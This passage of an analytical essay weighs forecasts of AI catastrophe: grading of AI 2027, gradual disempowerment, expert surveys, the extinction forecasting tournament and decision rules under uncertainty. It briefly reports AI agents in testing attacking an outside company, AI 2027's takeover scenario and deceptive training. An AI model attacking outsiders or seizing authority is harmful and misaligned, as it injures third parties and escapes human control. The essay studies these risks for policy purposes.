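Both camps also recommend audits, public reporting by AI companies and technical expertise inside government, so a planner can justify these without estimating the probability of takeoff.

### The evidence by late 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compares its story with events and estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the story's pace. It finds that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, but that the race between American companies was closer than it had expected, with leads of up to two months instead of three to nine.

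The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. The authors averaged this way because seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, which they thought gave the subject too much weight. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75%. The authors graded their own predictions, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

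If progress continues at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 will run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, in which case the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The record so far suggests a delay of a year or two, which is much too short to make AI progress the decades-long process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

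But the grading covers the less controversial part of the forecast. For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends. From 2027 it depends on AI speeding up AI research, and its authors warned at the time that they were much less sure about that part. The forecast could be accurate for the first two years and still be completely wrong about the acceleration. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* added that nobody can yet grade the claims about alignment in the same way, because there is no agreed way to measure alignment.

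The group's forecast dates grew later during 2025. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group reports slightly earlier dates and says it is somewhat more confident, thanks to better modelling and evidence. The update forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. An automated coder might arrive well before a superintelligence, or without one ever following.

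Anthropic has reported figures for 2026 on how much of its own research AI leads, but it has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Both camps could have predicted this. In their joint statement, they expect that when AI automates part of the research process, the remaining parts will limit the pace, so progress will speed up only modestly. They disagree about what happens when AI can do the remaining parts too. AI could lead nearly all the work while the slowest human step still limits the pace, so a high share of AI-led work is weak evidence of a takeoff unless the pace also increases.

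More direct evidence about control came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm mainly after deployment, but these agents harmed an outside company during testing.

The attack also supports, in one respect, Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect failures and rely on ordinary security and human intervention to keep each one small. Existing institutions did contain this one. A contained failure shows companies where their testing is unsafe while the stakes are still fairly low.

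The timing of the harm is probably more informative than the fact that the system was contained. A more capable system might be harder to contain, so success with this one is only limited evidence that its successors can be contained. But the gap that the attack exposed would remain for any system that a company tests with access to powerful tools. In the earlier formula, *r* was the probability that external limits fail after AI research has accelerated. The attack is a reason to raise *r* somewhat, because slow deployment can't protect anyone from a system that does harm before deployment. It has little bearing on whether the research will accelerate.

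### Losing control without a takeoff

Some researchers think catastrophe could arrive at about the speed Narayanan and Kapoor expect of AI in general. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two such accounts, both from 2025.

In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, AI systems become better than human experts in many connected fields, and people lose influence as others stop needing them. Firms replace workers with AI and eventually make economic decisions without human help. AI-generated material changes the culture and may exploit human weaknesses. Governments run by AI become effective but give citizens no way to take part. These institutions gradually stop serving human interests, and by the time this is obvious, it is practically irreversible.

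Kasirzadeh describes an accumulation of smaller harms, including manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and rights violations. Each weakens society's ability to cope with the others, until a chain of events causes an irreversible collapse.

Narayanan and Kapoor name several of the same harms in their essay, including mass surveillance, inequality and the erosion of trust. They describe these as large and systemic but less than catastrophic. But Kasirzadeh argues that harms that are moderate separately may be much worse together. Suppose there are five harms, each worth 10 units if it occurred alone. If they don't affect one another, the total is 50. If each multiplies the severity of every other by 1.5, each grows to 10 × 1.5⁴, or about 51, and the total is about 253.

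That difference is enough to reverse the objection's result. At a probability of 5%, a takeoff has to do more than 19 times the harm of gradual change to account for more of the expected harm. A takeoff that does 1,000 units of harm is 20 times as bad as the five separate harms, which is just above that threshold. It is only about four times as bad as the compounded harms, which is well below it.

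Jedlička doubts that events would follow either account. He thinks both rely too heavily on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. In both accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse, and people don't organise against what is happening to them or fight over it, although people have usually done so when a new technology threatened them. He also argues that what people believe about AI will affect the outcome, much as a false rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money.

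This is a strong criticism of the accounts as forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor could use it too, since it gives reasons to expect society to correct its course. But Kulveit and colleagues could answer that strikes and elections give people power because employers need workers and governments need citizens, and that both needs shrink in the world they describe. If so, resistance would be most effective early, when the damage is still small and many people are enjoying the benefits.

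Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, whether or not it ever arrives. On this view, the most serious disruption might come from the reaction to AI. In AI 2027, for example, OpenBrain's leaders believe that superintelligence is near and that China will get there first, so they keep using a system that their own researchers distrust. They might take the same risk even if their beliefs were false.

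Gradual disempowerment, like fast takeoff, may be improbable and extremely harmful, so an objection based only on fast takeoff describes the tail too narrowly. Adding gradual disempowerment to the two-world example, again with invented numbers, gives three possible futures.

| Future | Probability | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change under human control | 85% | 10 | 8.5 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 10% | 500 | 50 |
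| Harmful fast takeoff | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |

The median outcome is still gradual change under human control, but it accounts for only 8% of the expected harm, so the case against planning around it is stronger than before. Fast takeoff's share of the expected harm has fallen from 84% to 46%, which weakens the case for concentrating on it. A government that prepared only for takeoff would watch for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which might never come under gradual disempowerment.

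Narayanan and Kapoor can answer the threat of takeoff by pointing to everything that slows AI down. That doesn't answer the threat of gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if AI spread over decades, provided that people kept handing over decisions because AI made better ones. Against this, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their recommendation that people stay in control, but their forecast of slow diffusion doesn't guarantee that people will want to.

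Even in AI 2027, officials spend about two years willingly handing authority to AI before the final takeover, so the distinction between a fast catastrophe and a slow one is less sharp than it may seem. Keeping people responsible for important decisions could help against both.

### Where 272 experts place severe harm

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's answers and revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered harm over the following five years.

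The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organisations went on as they were. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition.

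Those percentages don't settle whether the objection is right, even though many of the risks don't need a takeoff, because the study counted harms of very different severity as catastrophic. More than a million deaths qualified, but so did a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a severe hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent and that some experts may have concentrated on money. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not as frequencies checked against events.

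The categories don't match the distinction between takeoff and gradual change either. "Dangerous capabilities" covers deception, weapons design and AI systems that copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. A system could have all these abilities even if AI research never accelerated. The five-year period also leaves out much of what the argument is about, since Lifland's median for strong AGI was 2035 and gradual disempowerment might take decades.

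The study is more useful on what people can do. Saeri and colleagues also asked experts about a future in which organisations take pragmatic steps to reduce the risks. In that scenario, the number of risks to which the experts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. The experts evidently think such steps would do some good.

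The panel's figures also can't show that most of the expected harm lies in the more probable catastrophes. Suppose that every catastrophe from dangerous capabilities killed one million people. At a probability of 21.5%, that would be 215,000 expected deaths. An event that killed all eight billion people alive would match that figure with a probability of only one in 37,000. It would account for 37 times as many expected deaths if its true probability were one in a thousand, but less than a twentieth as many if it were one in a million. Even a careful panel probably couldn't tell those two probabilities apart.

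## The extinction forecasting tournament: can tail probabilities be trusted?

In the two-world example, takeoff accounted for most of the expected harm at a probability of 5% but less than half at 0.5%, so planners need an estimate of that probability. The most careful attempt so far to produce such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that it had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years and 89 were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

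### What the forecasters said

Participants made their own forecasts, then compared reasons in teams and revised their numbers. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. They couldn't reward forecasts about 2100 for matching the outcome, because the outcome won't be known for decades and nobody would be left to pay if humanity went extinct. They instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other participants' answers. This method rests on the assumption that careful thought brings people closer to the truth, so a forecaster's best guess at other careful people's answers is their own honest estimate.

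The table gives each group's median forecasts, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

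If the figures in the first row were probabilities of the takeoff world, the AI experts' median of 3% would mean 30 units of expected harm from takeoff and 9.7 from the gradual world, so most of the expected harm would lie outside the likely case. With the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, takeoff would contribute only 3.8 units and the gradual world almost 10, so most of the harm would lie in the likely case.

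The substitution is rough, because the question counted only outcomes in which AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Several teams gave low probabilities because they saw no reason for an AI to hunt down people in remote jungles and on small islands. A takeover in which the AI let most people live wouldn't count. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction.

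Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction from AI at least 12% and another quarter gave it 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, the cutoff for the highest quarter of estimates was only 1%.

Part of the gap was about timing. After the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of extinction on the assumption that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters among them raised their median for 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, only about a factor of two apart. The follow-up question didn't require AI to be the cause, so its answers are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones.

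The institute also asked how participants would spend an additional $10,000 on reducing such risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters gave AI extinction a low probability and thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI one. They presumably thought AI risk received too little money. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

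### Why so few people changed their minds

Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine to produce agreed estimates. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion.

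They say this would be puzzling if participants weighed the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. Two findings fit that explanation. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

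The format may also partly explain why participants failed to converge. They argued in comment threads with a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The failure to converge is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that argument can't change people's minds.

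About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about extinction, so a random sample of AI researchers might have given a lower median forecast.

A separate survey of the public showed that estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very rare events. A member of the institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities, but added that hardly anyone had studied forecasts of very unlikely events.

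The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people it recruited because they disagreed. It reports that the worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. We can infer little about informed opinion in general from this 167-fold gap, because the organisers had picked people from the two ends of the range. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, presents the results as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

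In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disputes by using language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. On extinction, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

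This is mildly encouraging, because evidence can change beliefs about causes more easily than it can change values. But the most informative evidence about whether people could recover from losing control of AI would come from actually losing it.

### How the forecasts have held up

The Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts when 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, while experts gave 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance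 and experts 8.6%.

This counts against the superforecasters on AI, but less than four separate failures would. All four tests depend on how quickly AI systems improve, so a single mistaken belief could have made every forecast wrong. The experts may also have done better partly because they expected faster change in general. They were further off than the superforecasters on green technology. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50.

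Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change. That rule did well partly because many questions concerned improbable events that didn't happen, and it would also do well in every year before a catastrophe.

The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It found no significant correlation between how accurately people had forecast the first few years and how worried they were about extinction.

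The superforecasters expected slower technical progress than has occurred, which is a reason to raise *q*, the chance that AI research accelerates sharply. Their errors give almost no reason to change *r*, the chance that external limits then fail, because none of the four tests measured whether institutions can contain a capable system.

Newer surveys also provide more information about *q*. In one the institute published in 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI compressing years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A critic questioned whether the survey's wording justified presenting the answers as probabilities. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave much higher figures for AI catastrophe than the tournament's participants did, but their study defined catastrophe much more broadly.

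### The case against using such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on any of these figures. In the July 2024 essay they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

The first is to count similar past events, known as a reference class. Insurers can count millions of car accidents, and their estimates might differ by 20% depending on which drivers they include. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths from AI so far would probably yield a very low risk, but it would describe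 today's technology rather than the technology people fear.

Forecasters can also estimate tail probabilities from a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids hit Earth, though they have never observed such an impact, because they know how impact frequency falls with asteroid size. No comparable law relates computing power to the probability of losing control of AI.

The forecaster can also cite past success as a reason for trust. In the essay's thought experiment, forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a true chance of one in 10,000. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). When the rare event doesn't happen, G's penalty is 0.01²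 = 0.0001 and F's is practically zero. A single ordinary forecast of 60% for something that doesn't happen adds a penalty of 0.36, so luck on everyday questions far outweighs the difference between F and G.

Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that F outscores G. The number grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the lowest probability G ever reports, so an ε of 1% requires about a trillion forecasts. With the logarithmic score, which penalises overconfidence more heavily, the number is about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million for the same ε. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks.

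The conclusion is too strong. The calculation spreads the true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, so only one question in a hundred tests the difference. Someone could instead give G a thousand unrelated questions about events with a true chance of one in 10,000. G would expect about ten of the events to happen, but probably none would. If 1% were correct, the chance of seeing none in a thousand would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, so the exaggeration would be obvious. Such a test can't show whether someone who is accurate about rare floods and bank failures is also accurate about AI. This reference class problem is deeper than the scoring problem, which largely follows from it.

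The essay also gives reasons to expect the published numbers to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are also reasons the numbers could be too low, but find them less persuasive and set them aside. They argue that the burden of proof falls on people who would use high estimates to restrict others' freedom. That may be a fair rule for a legislature, but a planner who wants the most accurate estimate has to correct errors in both directions.

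Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament's data, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities can still be useful for policy. They make forecasters accountable for their claims about AI progress, and they can be used alongside scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this for milestones such as test results or effects on employment, which they think forecasters can usefully predict. The two sides disagree about whether success with milestones is evidence that forecasters can also predict extinction, and the tournament's results so far suggest that it is weak evidence.

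A reader of the essay raised a problem that neither side had addressed. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable just to sell them. A forecast of 3% therefore includes a guess about what companies and governments will do. To choose between policies, a planner needs to know how the probability would differ under each, and the tournament's questions didn't cover that.

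### Unreliable is not the same as low

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are guesses, it doesn't follow that a planner should act as if the probability were zero, or even small.

Take two forecasters, one who says 0.1% and one who says 10%, and suppose a planner thinks each is equally likely to be right. The probability she should use is the simple average,

(0.1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.05%.

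To see why, imagine 2,000 planets in the same position. On half of them the risk turns out to be 10%, so about 100 are destroyed. On the other half it is 0.1%, so about one is destroyed. The total is 101 out of 2,000, or 5.05%. The low estimate hardly affects this average, which would still be 5% if that estimate were one in a billion.

Many people who combine forecasts prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together. Here it is √(0.001 × 0.1) = 0.01, or 1%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 1.04%. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% have a simple average of about 10% and a geometric mean of about 1.5%, so the choice of rule changes the answer more than most new evidence would.

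The simple average is right when one of two accounts is true and the planner doesn't know which, as with the earlier reader who divided her confidence between AI 2027 and the normal-technology view. The geometric mean makes more sense when both forecasters are estimating the same quantity and each is wrong by some random factor. Each rule gives too much influence to one kind of extreme forecast. If a third forecaster says one in a billion, the geometric mean falls from 1% to 0.005%, while the simple average falls only to 3.4%. A forecast of 90% can similarly distort the simple average by pulling it upward.

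Bates takes the second view in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI and argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that, more likely than not, we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That may be true, but it describes the median world, and a planner who doesn't know which world she is in needs the average across all of them. The comments on the essay didn't settle the matter. One commenter defended the geometric mean of odds as a sound default but granted that there was a reasonable argument for the simple average too.

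Narayanan and Kapoor's July 2024 essay contains the same confusion in its discussion of one supposed bias. They observe that scoring rules encourage a forecaster with a wide range of estimates to report the mean, when the median might better express what she believes. They treat this as a reason to think the published numbers are inflated, but expected harm depends on the mean.

### What if the reassuring argument is wrong?

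Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would produce black holes or other objects that could destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the planet. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg asked how much an argument like this should reassure us if it gives a tiny probability of disaster but might itself be mistaken.

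Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the claim that the reassuring argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it isn't. Suppose P(X|A) is one in a billion in a safety report. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, the possibility of error adds a risk of one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. These numbers are invented, but such errors do occur. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg cite the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, which released more than twice the energy its designers expected because they had treated one form of lithium as inert.

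For AI, let A be the argument that external limits will prevent a takeoff. Someone who is 90% confident in it, and who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is wrong, must accept a risk of at least

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

or 1%, however small the risk would be if the limits held. To get down to 0.1% she would have to be 99% confident in the argument or think a catastrophe only 1% likely without it. Few people claim 99% confidence in any theory of how society will respond to a new technology.

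Narayanan and Kapoor accept the principle behind this, quoting Nick Bostrom's point that the chance of error in a risk assessment is part of the risk. But they argue that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, so anyone who follows Bostrom's advice ends up with a guess.

This is the main weakness of the collider argument when people use it to produce a number. The 10% chance of catastrophe if the limits fail is no better supported than the forecasts it was meant to replace. Someone who thinks people would nearly always regain control could put it at 0.1%, which would lower the minimum risk to one in 10,000. The formula shows that a planner can't get a very low probability from one good argument alone, but it doesn't establish how high the probability should be.

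Several independent arguments can support a lower risk estimate than one can. If two arguments for safety each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1% and the minimum risk falls to 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor give several arguments, including slow adoption, commercial caution and engineering controls. But they expect that if they are wrong, they will be "wrong wholesale". Their arguments would then tend to fail together, and the minimum risk would stay close to 1%.

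The formula also applies to remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their July 2024 essay pointed out that if extinction probabilities are as unreliable as they say, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. Supporters of restrictions have the same problem, since their argument that a policy is safe may also be wrong.

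### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has a more general objection to acting on alarming estimates. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), he argues that people should treat a rough estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, meaning what they believed before seeing it. The noisier the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior. If someone claims on flimsy evidence that a charity does a thousand times as much good as any other, the most likely explanation is an error.

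In the simplest case, the prior and the error both follow bell curves, and the weight on the new estimate is

*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the prior and σ is that of the error. For a probability that might be wrong by a large factor, it is easier to work in powers of ten. Suppose a planner's prior for AI catastrophe is centred on 0.1% (10⁻³), with a standard deviation of one power of ten. A forecaster tells her 10% (10⁻¹), and she thinks the forecast has an error of two powers of ten. Then *w* = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. She moves a fifth of the way from −3 to −1, which takes her to −2.6, or about 0.25%. If she trusted the forecast more, and put its error at one power of ten, she would move halfway and reach 1%.

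This partly answers the 5.05% above, because it shows that an alarming guess should count for less than a well-founded estimate. But 0.25% is the median of what she should now believe. She is still very unsure, and her uncertainty is skewed toward higher probabilities, so the mean of her possible probabilities is about 2%, eight times the median.

Shrinking a forecast toward a prior can also raise it. Someone with a prior of 1% who sees an unreliable forecast of 0.01% should settle on an estimate above 0.01%. When the evidence is poor, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a good basis for choosing a reference class from which to set one. A planner who starts from the record of new technologies, none of which has caused human extinction, will have a very low prior, while one who starts from what happened to less capable species when more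 capable ones arrived will have a much higher one.

A related problem arises when people compare many estimates. In 2006 the decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler described the "optimizer's curse". Someone who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one that looks best will on average be disappointed, because its lead is probably due in part to a favourable error. With three equally good options and independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85σ.

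When planners rank possible disasters by expected harm, they have probably overestimated the harm of the one at the top. This effect is strongest where the estimates are vaguest. Estimates for AI extinction are about as vague as any, so planners have good reason to discount them, but not to zero. They can't work out the right discount without knowing how large the errors are.

### Can risk models do better?

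Engineers in other fields have made progress on a version of this problem. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor safety that split a possible disaster into the failures of individual parts. Its analysts gave each failure a probability and combined the probabilities to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, doubt that this method will carry over to AI without major changes. It requires engineers to list the ways a system can fail, and general-purpose AI can fail in ways that nobody has listed. After a workshop with 22 experts, they report no consensus on the best methods, although the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for companies to use "state of the art" ones. They find that researchers now describe catastrophic scenarios in more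 detail but have few ways to estimate their probabilities.

Jackson and colleagues examine a proposal to use Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on earlier ones. A forecaster using one would have to state, for example, how likely a cyberattack is to succeed once the attacker has found a way in, and revise that figure when a new test comes out. This would make disagreements like those in the tournament easier to locate, but it wouldn't remove them, because experts still have to supply many of the numbers. Jackson and colleagues also consider only misuse in cyberattacks and weapons and parts of the loss-of-control problem, where tests provide at least some evidence of what AI systems can do.

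*Dark Speculation* starts from a more basic problem, which is that nobody can assign probabilities to disasters nobody has thought of. It proposes pairing scenario writers with insurance underwriters, following an American precedent. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, insurers have had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. They can do this because they know which buildings and workers they cover. But they estimate only how much the attack would cost, not how likely it is. An AI version would probably improve estimates of the harm, *H*, sooner than estimates of *p*.

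For some decisions a rough estimate of *p* is enough. In the earlier comparison, policy A cut gradual-world harm by 20%, and the stronger version of policy B cut takeoff harm by 5%. If B has no side effect, it prevents more expected harm when 50*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or *p* is above about 3.8%. If the tournament's figures for AI extinction were probabilities of takeoff, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% would both favour A, despite differing eightfold. With the two forecasters who said 0.1% and 10%, the planner's choice would depend on how she combined their estimates. She would choose B if she used the simple average, about 5%, and A if she used the geometric mean, 1%.

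## Asteroid 2024 YR4, swine flu and COVID-19: acting on uncertain warnings

A planner who can't settle on a probability may be able to wait for a better one. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor class the risk that advanced AI might turn catastrophically against its users' intentions as "speculative" because they think research could eventually settle the question. Alexander thinks the label invites governments to ignore the danger. Whether waiting is safe depends on what happens in the meantime, and that differed greatly after the warnings about asteroid 2024 YR4, swine flu and COVID-19.

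### Speculative and stochastic risks

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a speculative risk is the asteroid 2024 YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was already on a course that would either hit or miss, so the 2% reflected only the limits of their measurements. Better measurements can remove this kind of uncertainty, which is called epistemic. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the asteroid with nuclear war. If an analyst gives nuclear war a 10% chance over the next decade, most of the uncertainty is stochastic, because it comes from crises and decisions that haven't happened yet. More observation now is unlikely to resolve it.

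Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that pursues the goal of making paperclips until it has taken over the resources people need to survive. The story depends on people giving great power to a system that takes its orders absurdly literally, and they doubt that people would do this. Research can show whether such assumptions hold for the AI systems that companies build, and the true risk may be zero.

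Part of the risk doesn't fit this definition. Research might show that a certain way of training AI produces deceptive systems, but it couldn't show whether a company in a hurry would use that method anyway. That depends on future decisions, as nuclear war does.

### Alexander's objections

In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander calls the distinction incoherent, because forecasts of nuclear war rest on judgement too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put the chance of each event, nuclear war or AI catastrophe, at either 0% or 100%. In both cases, unknown facts could be decisive, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon. Alexander accepts that AI is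 harder to forecast than nuclear war, but regards this as a difference of degree.

The spread of the nuclear forecasts is a weak objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. They distinguish questions that more evidence would settle from those it wouldn't, and forecasters can disagree about both kinds. The point about unknown facts is a stronger objection, since it suggests that most real risks involve both.

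Alexander also accuses them of inconsistency, because they worry that AI will erode social trust although nobody knows whether it will. They can fairly answer that this worry has a precedent, since the Industrial Revolution disrupted societies in comparable ways, whereas no technology has yet escaped human control.

His more important objection is that even if the distinction were sound, being very unsure about a danger wouldn't justify acting as if it didn't exist. This is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor may not disagree. Alexander acknowledges that they "make no explicit recommendations" about speculative risks as a category, and that he is interpreting them when he says they want policymakers to focus elsewhere.

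The essay recommends more funding for research on AI risks and says governments should treat gathering evidence as a goal in its own right. Its main approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, which means taking measures in advance to limit the damage if harm occurs. It also urges policymakers to get better at changing course in case AI develops differently from what its authors expect. These recommendations suggest that they do not want governments to ignore the possibility.

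The remaining disagreement is about costlier measures, and whether a planner can leave them until the research has produced an answer.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a planner receives a warning that is true with probability *p*. If it is true and she does nothing, the harm will be *H*. A precaution that costs *C* would prevent all the harm if taken now. If she waits, she will find out for certain whether the warning is true, but by then a share *d* of the harm will be unavoidable.

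Acting now costs *C* whatever happens. If she waits, she pays for the precaution only if the warning proves true, but in that case she also suffers the harm that she can no longer prevent. The expected cost of waiting is therefore *pC* + *pdH*, and waiting is better when

(1 − *p*)*C* > *pdH*.

The left-hand side is the expected cost of acting on a false alarm, and the right-hand side is the expected harm from delay. With a probability of 3%, a harm of 1,000 units and a precaution that costs 10, waiting is better if *d* is below about 0.32. If delay does no harm, waiting cuts her expected cost from 10 units to 0.3. If delay makes half the harm unavoidable, waiting raises her expected cost to 15.3 units, so she should act at once.

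All this assumes that an answer comes. If it never does, waiting is the same as doing nothing, which has an expected loss of 30 units. So even if research could settle whether a risk is zero, the planner needs some idea of when it will, and of how much she will still be able to do by then.

### An asteroid almost eight years away

A survey telescope in Chile first detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and monitoring centres soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to cause serious blast damage.

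Two international groups had already agreed when they would respond to such a discovery. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories around the world, issues a warning when an object more than about 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), through which space agencies prepare missions against asteroids, becomes active when the chance is above 1% and the object is larger than 50 metres.

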